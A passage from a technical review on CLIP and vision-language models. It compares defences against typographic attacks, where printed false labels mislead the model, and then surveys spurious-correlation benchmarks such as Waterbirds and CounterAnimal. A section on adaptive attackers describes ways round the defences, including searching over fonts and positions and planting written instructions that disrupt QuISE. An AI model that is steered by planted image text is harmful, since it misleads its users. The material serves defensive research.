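The simplest defence, which needs no training, is to add a label that describes the attack, such as "a clock with a note that reads taxi", and count a match with it as "clock". But the user has to know the word in advance or run text recognition on every image. The model also has to distinguish this label from "a photo of a taxi", a distinction it learns little about from web captions. None of the studies described below tested this defence.

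Azuma and Matsui instead trained an artificial word, Defense-Prefix, that goes directly before the class name in each label sentence. The text encoder represents every word as a vector, and the vector for this new word is the only thing that training changes. Each training example is a pair of images, a clean one $x$ and a copy $\bar{x}$ with a false class name printed on it. The loss is

$$L = -\log p_{\mathrm{DP}}(y \mid \bar{x}) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{DP}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

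where $y$ is the correct label, $p$ stands for the zero-shot probabilities with ordinary labels, and $p_{\mathrm{DP}}$ for those with the prefix. The first term rewards the correct answer on the attacked image. The second term is zero when the prefix leaves the probabilities on the clean image unchanged, and grows as they drift apart. Azuma and Matsui set λ to 3 and trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

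With OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the prefix raised average accuracy on three sets of photographs with sticky notes from 46.8% to 64.5%. Average accuracy on ten clean datasets fell only from 61.6% to 60.9%, but to 55.4% when the team trained without the second term. When the prefix was placed at the end of the sentence instead, accuracy on the sticky-note photographs rose only to 55.7%.

A trained prefix also works in other systems that use the same text encoder. Azuma and Matsui added one, without further training, to the object detector RegionCLIP. When the detector was given the correct boxes, the prefix raised its score under attack on COCO from 25.0 to 41.0 and did not lower its score on clean images. When the detector had to find the boxes itself, the prefix raised its score under attack only from 11.0 to 14.4.

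Defense-Prefix changes only the label sentences, so the written word still affects the image embedding. The prefix therefore can't protect a system that uses image features without label sentences, such as the linear probe that Goh and colleagues attacked. But stored image embeddings remain valid, and a user who wants the model to read text in images can leave the prefix out.

### Removing writing from the embedding

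Materzyńska and colleagues tried to remove the writing from the embedding itself. They trained a matrix *W* that reduces CLIP's 512-number embeddings to 256 numbers, with the aim of keeping what the picture shows and losing what it spells. Each training example combines an ImageNet image $x$, its label $y$, a random string $t$, a picture $v$ of that string on a white background, and a copy $x'$ of the image with the string printed on it. Let $\ell(a,b)$ be a contrastive loss that is small when $a$ and $b$ match after the projection. The full objective is

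$$L = \ell(x,y)+\ell(x',y)+\ell(x',x)-\ell(v,t)-\ell(x',v)-\ell(x',t)+\gamma\,\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

The first three terms reward *W* for matching an image to its label and to its clean copy, whether or not the image has text on it. The next three penalise it for matching anything to the string. The last term keeps the directions that *W* retains at right angles to one another, so the projection doesn't distort the rest of the embedding. Without this term, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell to 12.9%.

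The final version used only one of the three subtracted terms. It raised accuracy on the team's own photographs from 49.4% to 77.2%, and on ImageNet images with random strings from 33.0% to 40.6%. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. The model also lost almost all of its ability to read. Its accuracy at matching a picture of an English word to the right word out of about 20,000 fell from 76.3% to 1.4%.

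Such thorough suppression of reading didn't make the model more robust. A version without the subtracted terms still read 8.5% of the words and was about one percentage point more accurate on ImageNet images, both with and without added text.

The team also trained an opposite projection, meant to keep the spelling and discard the picture. With only 64 numbers, it recognised written words better than the full embedding did. Information about spelling therefore takes up a small part of the embedding, so some of the accuracy lost on clean images may come from halving the embedding's length rather than from removing that information.

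The projection reduces accuracy more on other kinds of image. When Azuma and Matsui applied it to their ten clean datasets, average accuracy fell by 12 points. It even lowered accuracy on images of car models with false names added, from 21.0% to 15.8%.

### Mixing old and new weights

PAINT, which Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts by fine-tuning the image encoder on attacked images. Fine-tuning can damage other abilities, so PAINT then mixes the new weights with the original ones:

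$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

With α at 0 the model is unchanged, and with α at 1 it is fully fine-tuned. Azuma and Matsui used 0.35. If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.20 to 0.40, for example, the patched model uses 0.27. They compared all three early defences on OpenAI's ViT-B/32:

| Defence | Clean, ten datasets | Printed false names, ten datasets | Sticky notes, three sets |
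|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

PAINT did best on printed text and worst on real notes. It was trained on text printed in the same way as the test text, so it may have partly learned what that text looks like. Defense-Prefix was trained on the same kind of images, but it had only one vector to adjust, so it had less capacity to learn the text's appearance.

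In the last column, a set of 110 photographs counts as much as RTA-100, which has 1,000. On RTA-100 alone, Defense-Prefix scored 58.0%, the projection 57.6% and PAINT 53.6%, compared with 47.2% for the undefended model. The prefix's main advantage over the projection is therefore that it loses less accuracy on clean images.

### Switching off attention heads

More recent defences leave the model's weights unchanged and suppress the attention heads that carry information about text to the class token. Dyslexify, by Hufe and colleagues, finds these heads by testing them one after another on labelled images. Liu and colleagues published a training-free method in July 2026 that scores random directions in each head's output by how much they depend on patches containing text. It selects every head whose average score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for its layer, and stops the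 class token from taking information from the patches in those heads. The selection uses 1,280 unlabelled images and takes less than a minute per model, compared with about an hour for Dyslexify's search on the Base model and about four hours for training Defense-Prefix.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on five encoders trained on LAION-2B. The table shows the averages, with the photographs of Materzyńska and colleagues in the fourth column:

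| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | 180 photographs | PAINT set | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3% | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Training-free selection | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |

The training-free method beat Defense-Prefix by 7 to 11 points, mostly because the prefix worked less well in large encoders. On RTA-100, the two methods were about 3 points apart in the Base model (68.7% and 65.6%) but nearly 13 points apart in the H model. On the 180 photographs, the prefix raised the Base model's accuracy from 52.2% to 84.4%, but the largest model's only from 48.3% to 50.0%.

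Small gaps in the fourth column mean little, because the same five encoders with no defence averaged 45.6% on those photographs in Liu and colleagues' later study, nearly 6 points less than here. Neither study reran PAINT or the learned projection, so those two can be compared only on the older ViT-B/32 results.

The column for clean images overstates how well Defense-Prefix preserves accuracy, because the method was trained on the same 100 classes. When Hufe and colleagues tested it on the Large model, it raised accuracy on those classes by 1.9 points but lowered accuracy on aircraft types by 3.4 points. Dyslexify lowered accuracy on aircraft types by 1.7 points.

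Chat models gain very little from this approach. When Liu and colleagues silenced the selected heads in seven of them, accuracy on RIO-Bench's attacked object questions rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models and by at most 0.2 in InternVL3.5. Accuracy on clean images barely changed (−0.3 to +0.6 points). Many of these models' encoders have no class token, so the team scored the heads using the first visual token instead, which may have made the selection less accurate.

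### Editing the picture

A defence that edits the picture works with any model, including one that users can reach only through a company's servers. Hufe and colleagues tried the simplest version, blurring, and found that it protected better than their head ablation. Blurring changed accuracy on clean images by less than 0.3 points. Combining the two was no better than blurring alone, which suggests that ablation adds little once the text is illegible.

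QuISE, which Lu and colleagues designed for chat models, takes the question into account:

1. The chat model lists the text it sees in the image, and a text detector finds where it is.
2. The model picks out any text that might affect its answer to the user's question.
3. QuISE replaces this text with words that have nothing to do with the question or the image. It does this twice with different words, to produce two edited images.
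4. The model answers the question for both edited images. If the two answers agree, QuISE returns that answer, and otherwise it returns the model's answer for the original image.

Suppose a clock has a note reading "taxi" and the model is asked what object the picture shows. It should answer "clock" for both edited images, so QuISE returns "clock". If the model is asked what the note says, its answers for the two edited notes should differ, so QuISE uses the original image instead.

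Lu and colleagues compared QuISE with a cheaper defence from *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, which asks the model to look for suspicious text or logos before it answers. The table gives accuracy on 8,558 attacked images:

| Chat model | No defence | Prompt to inspect text | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% |
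| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% |

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks had caused and made about 1% of the correct answers wrong. The prompt corrected 19% to 29% of the errors and made 2% to 13% of the correct answers wrong. More than half of the images carried the name of a plausible wrong class, the hardest kind of attack in the test. On those images, QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 17.1% to 63.7%. On SCAM's handwritten notes, it raised accuracy from 89.7% to 98.6%.

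On clean photographs of aircraft, food and ImageNet objects, QuISE didn't turn any of the 9,006 answers from right to wrong. Its main drawback on these images is the extra computation. Whenever QuISE edits an image, the model must answer the question three times, in addition to the calls for finding text and checking the replacements.

### Keeping the ability to read

Permanent suppression is the easiest defence to deploy, but it loses the most reading ability. The projection removes nearly all of it, and Dyslexify lowered word-reading accuracy by up to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues recommend their modified models only where manipulation is a bigger danger than losing the ability to read text. This condition covers a skin-lesion classifier but not a shopping assistant that has to read packaging.

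Suppressing heads only on some inputs may not preserve a model's ability to read genuine text. Liu and colleagues added a gate to their later method that silences a head only when it fires unusually strongly. This reduced the harm to performance on clean images but weakened the protection. These heads respond to the form of writing, so a genuine street sign can trigger the gate just as a false label can. The gate mostly spares images without text, where the model doesn't need to read. Liu and colleagues left the effect on reading to future work.

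The results for chat models were also mixed. In a Gemma 3 model, the gate protected about as well as permanent suppression and halved its small performance loss on clean images. In a Qwen3-VL model, permanent suppression protected slightly better than the gate and caused no performance loss on clean images.

The user's question is a better guide to whether the text matters. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its usual score on two sets of questions that require reading. When Lu and colleagues used one edited image and always accepted the model's answer, it kept 40.5%. Requiring the same answer on three edited images raised the share kept to 83.2%, but repaired slightly fewer of the errors caused by attacks. Some loss probably remains because the model can guess the same wrong answer from the rest of the picture each time, which QuISE then accepts.

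Lu and colleagues also tried deleting the selected text. In the three open models, deletion gave 0.9 to 2.5 points more accuracy under attack than QuISE, but the share of the reading score that the models kept was 37 to 42 percentage points lower. As with blurring, the crudest treatment of the text protected best, so the main argument for QuISE is that it preserves more of the models' reading ability.

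Developers who control the weights can also train a chat model to decide when to read the text in an image. Waseda and colleagues' fine-tuning worked well on RIO-Bench's object questions, but if the added words in the training data are always false, a model could learn to reject true labels, such as "honey" on a jar of honey.

### Attackers who know about the defence

All these results come from attacks that were not designed to get round the defence. Researchers normally also test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to get round it, but none of the papers on the learned projection, Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify, QuISE or Liu and colleagues' two methods reports such a test.

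Hufe and colleagues call it infeasible to adapt an attack to their defence, because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written words. But an attacker can search by trial and error instead. Goh and colleagues searched for words this way, and an attacker could do the same with fonts and positions on a defended model. Hufe and colleagues have released their modified models, so anyone can run this search in private. They also warn that an attacker could design text to draw more attention from the heads they identified.

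Liu and colleagues describe some likely ways to get around their defence. Heavily warped or very faint writing might not activate the heads they silence, and an attack could work through heads that their method doesn't select. Changing only the wording or font is less likely to succeed, because the silenced heads respond to writing in general.

QuISE has a different weakness. It relies on the model under attack to list the text and decide which parts matter. Text that the model or the detector misses stays in the picture. A written instruction, such as one telling the model to report no text, might also interfere with the first step, before QuISE has edited anything.

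## How accurate is CLIP on the groups where the usual correlation fails?

Ordinary surroundings can mislead a model even when no one has planted a false label. For example, a model that expects ducks on water can misidentify a duck standing in a forest. Researchers mostly measure this kind of error with the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets. On Waterbirds, CLIP usually classifies 70–90% of the birds correctly overall, but fewer than half in the group where it does worst.

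### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs from one dataset and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and albatrosses, from landbirds, such as sparrows and woodpeckers. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background, compared with half in the test set.

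CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The usual task is to decide whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious cue is gender. The training set has 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men, so a classifier can gain accuracy by treating a man's face as evidence against blond hair.

A group is one combination of class and cue, such as waterbirds on land, and each dataset has four. If $A_g$ is the accuracy on group *g* and $w_g$ is the weight that the group receives, then

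$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g A_g, \qquad A_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g w_g A_g$$

### How an average hides a weak group

Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested OpenAI's CLIP on the four Waterbirds groups:

| Group | Accuracy | Test images | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.1% | 2,255 | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 90.5% | 2,255 | 184 |
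| Waterbirds on water | 88.3% | 642 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds on land | 70.1% | 642 | 56 |

The model misclassifies three in ten waterbirds on land, but its average accuracy over all 5,794 test images is still 91.3%. Most papers follow Sagawa and colleagues and weight each group by its share of the training set, which raises the average of the same four accuracies to 96.1%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a model could misclassify every one of them and still average 98.8% if it got everything else right.

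Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set makes sense for a classifier that will face data like its training data, but it means little for CLIP, which never trained on Waterbirds.

### Zero-shot results

Four papers report zero-shot results for OpenAI's models with the plain labels "waterbird" and "landbird" or close variants: *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022), *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023), *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) and *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025).

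| Encoder | Team | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 92.2% | 36.6% | 81.9% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Yang and colleagues | 90.8% | 44.9% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | Dehdashtian and colleagues | 77.3% | 39.6% | 82.3% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-101 | Zhang and Ré | 90.0% | 33.6% | – | – |
| ViT-B/32 | Zhang and Ré | 88.8% | 47.0% | – | – |
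| ViT-B/32 | Wu and Cai | 69.1% | 41.5% | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | Zhang and Ré | 88.1% | 34.0% | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | Wu and Cai | 79.8% | 25.8% | – | – |
| ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | 87.3% | 25.7% | 71.9% | 62.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | Dehdashtian and colleagues | 84.4% | 45.3% | 87.6% | 72.8% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | Yang and colleagues | 88.5% | 34.0% | – | – |

(Wu and Cai also list ViT-L/14, but their figures match those of Dehdashtian and colleagues to the decimal, so they are probably not a separate measurement.)

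All the worst-group results on Waterbirds are below the 50% that guessing between two labels would give. Studies differ on whether larger models do better. ViT-L/14 has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the five models in the table that Zhang and Ré tested, but it does better than ResNet-50 in the results of Dehdashtian and colleagues.

The gaps on CelebA are much smaller, at 6 to 15 points. Yang and colleagues left the dataset out because they found that CLIP was no less accurate on blond men. Their finding is consistent with the table because the worst group could be one of the other three. For example, Wu and Cai's label for the non-blond class was "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair", which doesn't fit the people in that class with grey or red hair.

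### Why published figures for the same model differ

The reported averages probably disagree partly because papers weight the groups differently. Yang and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set and got 90.8% for ResNet-50. Weighting the same four group accuracies by the number of test images gives 70.5%. A similar difference may explain why ViT-B/32 averages 88.8% in one paper and 69.1% in another, even though its worst-group accuracies are only 5.5 points apart.

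Worst-group accuracy can depend on the prompts, but not on the weights. Zhang and Ré tried several templates for each dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. For Waterbirds, that was "This is a picture of a …". Wu and Cai used "A photo of a …", and Yang and colleagues used the set of templates OpenAI had released.

Zhang and Ré also tried prompts that mention the cue, such as "a waterbird on a land background", and the effect varied by encoder. On Waterbirds, these prompts raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 55.9%, but ViT-L/14's only from 25.7% to 27.4%. On CelebA, the same approach raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy by 10 points and lowered ResNet-50's by about 3.

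Class names matter too. Ranasinghe and colleagues represented each class by the names of its species, such as "Mallard" and "Herring Gull", instead of "waterbird" and "landbird", and added a third label, "background". They also scored each part of the image separately and ignored the parts that matched "background" best. Their worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, apparently with ViT-B/16, for which the table above has 34.0% and 25.8%. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the species names and how much from ignoring the background. They report that the results vary substantially with the choice of prompts.

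The images may also differ between papers. According to the notes to *group DRO*, the code that accompanies Waterbirds, rerunning the script that builds the dataset produces a different one, because the script pairs birds and scenes at random. But every group has at least 642 test images, so a new random pairing should shift a group's accuracy by only a few points. It can't plausibly explain the 20-point gap between the two ViT-L/14 results.

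### Comparison with classifiers trained on the benchmark

Dehdashtian and colleagues compared zero-shot classification with two kinds of linear probe on CLIP's image features. They trained one normally, on the benchmark's labelled images. For the other they gave more weight to the rarer groups, using CLIP's own guesses about which group each image belonged to. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

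| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.6% | 45.3% | 75.9% | 72.8% |
| Probe, normal training | 13.2% | 65.4% | 13.1% | 30.4% |
| Probe, balanced groups | 54.2% | 66.5% | 89.9% | 83.9% |

The normally trained probe had the highest average accuracy of the three methods in every column, about 95% to 98%, but its worst-group accuracy was well below zero-shot CLIP's in three of the four columns. Training rewarded the probe for using the correlation, which holds for nearly all the training images. On CelebA in particular, zero-shot CLIP benefits from not having been trained on the benchmark's labels.

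Methods designed for the problem do much better than zero-shot CLIP. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied Group DRO, which uses group labels to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group. With CLIP's vision transformer, it reached 90.8% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 88.3% on the worst CelebA group, compared with 57.9% and 23.3% after normal training. Similar results are possible without CLIP. Zhang and Ré list seven methods that retrain an ordinary ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, with worst-group accuracy of 79–89% on Waterbirds and 80–90% on CelebA. But all of these methods need labelled images for the task, and they commonly need group labels too, if only to choose the settings.

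The results with CLIP's features also show that the image embedding contains enough information to identify most birds on the wrong background, so at least some of the zero-shot errors must come from how the model compares the embedding with the label sentences.

### Where the gap comes from

CLIP could have learned a link between bird and background from the web, where most photographs of ducks presumably show water, similar to the link in the Waterbirds training set, which it can't have learned from. You et al. plotted CLIP's embeddings of Waterbirds images in two dimensions and found that they separated more clearly by background than by kind of bird. Such plots are only suggestive because they discard most of the embedding.

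Wu and Cai compared each whole image with a version without the bird (or, for CelebA, without the hair). In a sample of 1,500 images, the more strongly CLIP favoured a label for the altered version, the more strongly it favoured that label for the whole image. For Waterbirds, the dataset's design would partly explain this if the sample included training images, in which the background usually matches the bird.

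The labels are the other possible source of error. "Waterbird" contains the word "water", so its sentence embedding may lie close to the embeddings of lake pictures, whether or not the pictures contain a bird. The dataset also counts kingfishers and waterthrushes as landbirds, although many of them live beside water.

The group accuracies that Yang and colleagues report suggest that the two sources affect different models to different degrees:

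| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |

ResNet-50's predictions depend heavily on the background. Its accuracy falls by 49 points on landbirds and 33 on waterbirds when the bird is moved to the wrong background. ViT-L/14 loses only 9 and 22 points, but its worst-group accuracy is lower because it misclassifies many waterbirds as landbirds even when they are on water. If the wording of the labels slightly raises the cosine similarity for "landbird" on almost every image, accuracy on waterbirds falls on both backgrounds.

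ViT-L/14 still appears less dependent on the background than ResNet-50 after correcting for the way differences in accuracy shrink near 100%, which could understate its dependence. If the difference between the two cosines is normally distributed within each group, the wrong background shifts it by about 1.6 standard deviations for landbirds and 1.1 for waterbirds in ResNet-50, and by about 1.2 and 0.6 in ViT-L/14. So lower worst-group accuracy doesn't necessarily mean stronger reliance on the background. Comparing the same class on both backgrounds measures that reliance better.

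Wu and Cai's tests of edited images also suggest that the background causes only some of the worst group's errors. When they gave ViT-L/14 only the bird, worst-group accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 45.3% for the full picture. If the background were the whole problem, removing it should have brought the worst group close to the 88.9% average. However, some of the remaining errors may come from the editing, because the edited pictures look unnatural and filling the background with noise lowered worst-group accuracy to 33.9%.

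CLIP can also do badly on a group when nobody has planted a cue. Zhang and Ré tested it on Living-17, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into broad classes such as "ape", which covers gibbons and gorillas. The ResNet-50 version averaged 86.7% accuracy but scored only 6.0% on its worst subgroup, and the ViT-L/14 version averaged 86.6% but scored 4.0%. (The paper's introduction assigns the 6.0% to CelebA, but its tables give it for Living-17.) Adding information about the subgroup to the prompts raised worst-subgroup accuracy to 30.0% for ResNet-50 and 48.0% for ViT-L/14. Much of ViT-L/14's failure therefore came from a class name that described the subgroup poorly.

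### Pacifiers and can openers

Waterbirds tests a cue that its makers chose in advance. Yang and colleagues also searched for unknown cues in ImageNet. They ran an object detector on the images of each class, then compared CLIP's accuracy on images with and without each detected object *s*:

$$\delta(s) = \text{accuracy with } s - \text{accuracy without } s$$

They used ImageNet's training images for the search, because the validation set has only 50 per class. These are the examples they give for CLIP's ResNet-50:

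| Class | Object that helps | Class it is confused with | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | baby | water bottle | 62.1 points |
| Can opener | can | letter opener | 45.2 points |
| Eraser | hand | pencil case | 18.5 points |
| Whistle | ring | padlock | 15.2 points |
| Pencil sharpener | pencil | pencil case | 8.4 points |

(The paper's text gives 69.1 points for the pacifier.) Supervised classifiers have similar weaknesses. Yang and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet that recognised 55% of Rhodesian ridgeback dogs but only 24% of those without a collar.

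Yang and colleagues attribute the pacifier result to babies and pacifiers appearing together in ImageNet. But CLIP didn't train on ImageNet's labels, so it more likely learned the association from web images and captions. The class names may also explain the result, as with "waterbird". "Baby pacifier", "can opener" and "pencil sharpener" each contain the name of the helpful object, so a picture of a baby matches part of the label even if the pacifier is hard to see. Testing the label "pacifier" by itself would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report this test.

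A large difference in accuracy also does not prove that CLIP relies on the can or the baby, because the researchers compared different photographs rather than removing the can or the baby from the same one. Photographs without a can may show less familiar can openers or unusual angles. Results from further training suggest that the two largest differences have different causes. When Yang and colleagues trained CLIP's final projection layers on pacifiers and water bottles in the normal way, accuracy on pacifiers without a baby rose from 30.8% to 96.2%. The same training on can openers and letter openers lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 68.0%. The researchers point out that can openers vary widely in design and share metal parts with cans, which makes the class hard to learn even without a spurious cue.

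## How much does CLIP rely on backgrounds in natural photographs?

Results on the pasted Waterbirds pictures may not carry over to ordinary photographs. CLIP also recognises animals in natural photographs less often on some backgrounds than on others. Researchers disagree about how much the background itself causes this, because an animal photographed in a different place may be harder to recognise for other reasons. When one team cut the animals out of their backgrounds, the gap in recognition between backgrounds shrank by a little under half for one of OpenAI's models.

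### How CounterAnimal works

The main test is CounterAnimal, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They discarded unclear and mislabelled pictures and sorted the rest by hand into 14 kinds of background, such as snow, grass, water and sky.

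They then classified the photographs with a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, using all 1,000 ImageNet class names as labels. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs on the background with the highest accuracy formed the "easy" group, and those on the background with the lowest formed the "hard" group. The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

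The best-known example is the polar bear, which this model recognised in 97.62% of photographs with snow and 70.91% of those with grass. On the same photographs, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell less, from 100% to 93.6%.

The groups were defined by accuracy, so a "hard" background could still be a common one. Wang and colleagues checked how common the backgrounds were by counting them in the 100 LAION-5B images that best matched each animal's name. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. The exceptions include the Arctic fox and the ptarmigan (a kind of grouse), which the model recognised better in snow although grass was slightly more common. Both animals turn white in winter and darker in summer, so their appearance changes along with the background.

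### Which models lose most

All the models that Wang and colleagues tested in full were less accurate on the hard group. This selection includes supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
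| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The average drop was 17.1 points for the 28 CLIP models and 14.0 points for the 15 supervised classifiers. The model in the first row has the largest drop partly because the groups were chosen from the backgrounds on which it did best and worst. When Wang and colleagues replaced their single prompt with OpenAI's 80 templates, that model's drop shrank to 23.5 points. They concluded that their selection had overfitted mainly to the prompt.

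Larger models had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 24.2 points for ViT-B/32 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. More data of the same kind helped little. With ViT-B/16, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. More heavily filtered data helped more, as the DataComp-1B row shows. Wang and colleagues attribute this to data quality, but DataComp's filter also favours images that resemble ImageNet's, which could help on a test made of ImageNet classes.

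Two early chat models lost fewer percentage points, but only because they were less accurate to begin with. With 20 candidate labels per animal, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, a loss of a quarter of its correct answers. Its encoder, tested alone, lost about a seventh.

### Why contrastive training doesn't remove the cue

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that contrastive training can teach a model to rely on the background. They consider two classes, with images and captions that both reflect an object feature and a background feature. The object feature has average strength 1 and standard deviation $\sigma_o$, and the background feature has average strength $\mu_b$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$. In training, the background matches the class with probability *p*, which is close to 1. The encoders are linear, and the loss is a simplified version of CLIP's.

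After training, the model in effect gives the object a weight of $w_o = 1+\sigma_o^2$ and the background a weight of $w_b = 2\mu_b p - 1$. When the background points to the wrong class, the error rate is, apart from a term that vanishes with enough data, at least

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{w_o-w_b}{\sqrt{w_o^2\sigma_o^2+w_b^2\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, suppose that $\sigma_o$ is 1, $\sigma_b$ is 0.5, $\mu_b$ is 2 and *p* is almost 1. The weights are then 2 for the object and 3 for the background. The model is right about 98% of the time when the background fits the class, but wrong at least 65% of the time when it doesn't.

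The theorem assumes a strong background feature that almost always matches the class, so it can't predict how much a real CLIP model relies on backgrounds. It also doesn't compare contrastive and supervised training. Wang and colleagues did so using coloured digits, with colour as the spurious cue. In one two-class setting, colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. When they reversed the colours at test time, accuracy was 16.4% after contrastive training and 17.1% after supervised training. The two methods were also close in accuracy in the other settings.

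Captions that mention the background didn't solve the problem either. When the team fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each kind of object usually had its own background colour, models trained on captions naming both object and colour were not meaningfully more robust than models fine-tuned as ordinary classifiers.

### Are the hard photographs simply harder?

A different background often comes with a different view of the animal. CLIP recognises vultures more accurately against the sky than in trees, but a vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested whether this accuracy gap remains without the background. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph, placed the animal on plain grey, and cropped and enlarged the image.

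With OpenAI's ViT-L/14, cropping shrank the gap between the easy and hard groups from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The remaining gap can't come from the background, so the animals in the hard group must also be harder to recognise. The 6.5-point drop is a rough estimate of the background's effect. It may be too high, because cropping also made small animals larger.

For some models, the cut-outs barely changed the gap. It stayed at about 10 points for the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on another heavily filtered dataset. Most of the CounterAnimal gap in these models may therefore come from the difficulty of the photographs.

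Cut-outs helped much more on some artificial test sets. The segmentation model outlines several objects per picture, so Rubinstein and colleagues had to choose one. Their best results use the outline for which CLIP gave the true label the highest probability, which a real user couldn't do. They also tried choosing the outline on which five CLIP models were most certain:

| Test, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | Whole picture | Cut-out chosen by certainty | Cut-out chosen with the true label |
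|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars (cars on city or country backgrounds), worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, generated pictures with odd settings | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |
| CounterAnimal, gap in points | 15.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

Using the true label hardly affected the CounterAnimal result, so it doesn't explain why the gap shrank. (The high Waterbirds score for whole pictures probably reflects the use of species names as labels.)

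### Which part of the picture causes the error

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, went further and attributed only a small share of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal to the background. Their method measures which parts of a picture support CLIP's answer. It groups patches with similar embeddings into clusters, which usually correspond to things like the animal, the grass or the sky. It then blocks all attention to one cluster at a time, in every layer. If $s$ is the original cosine similarity between the image and a label, and $s_k$ the similarity with cluster *k* blocked, the cluster's importance is

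$$w_k = \frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

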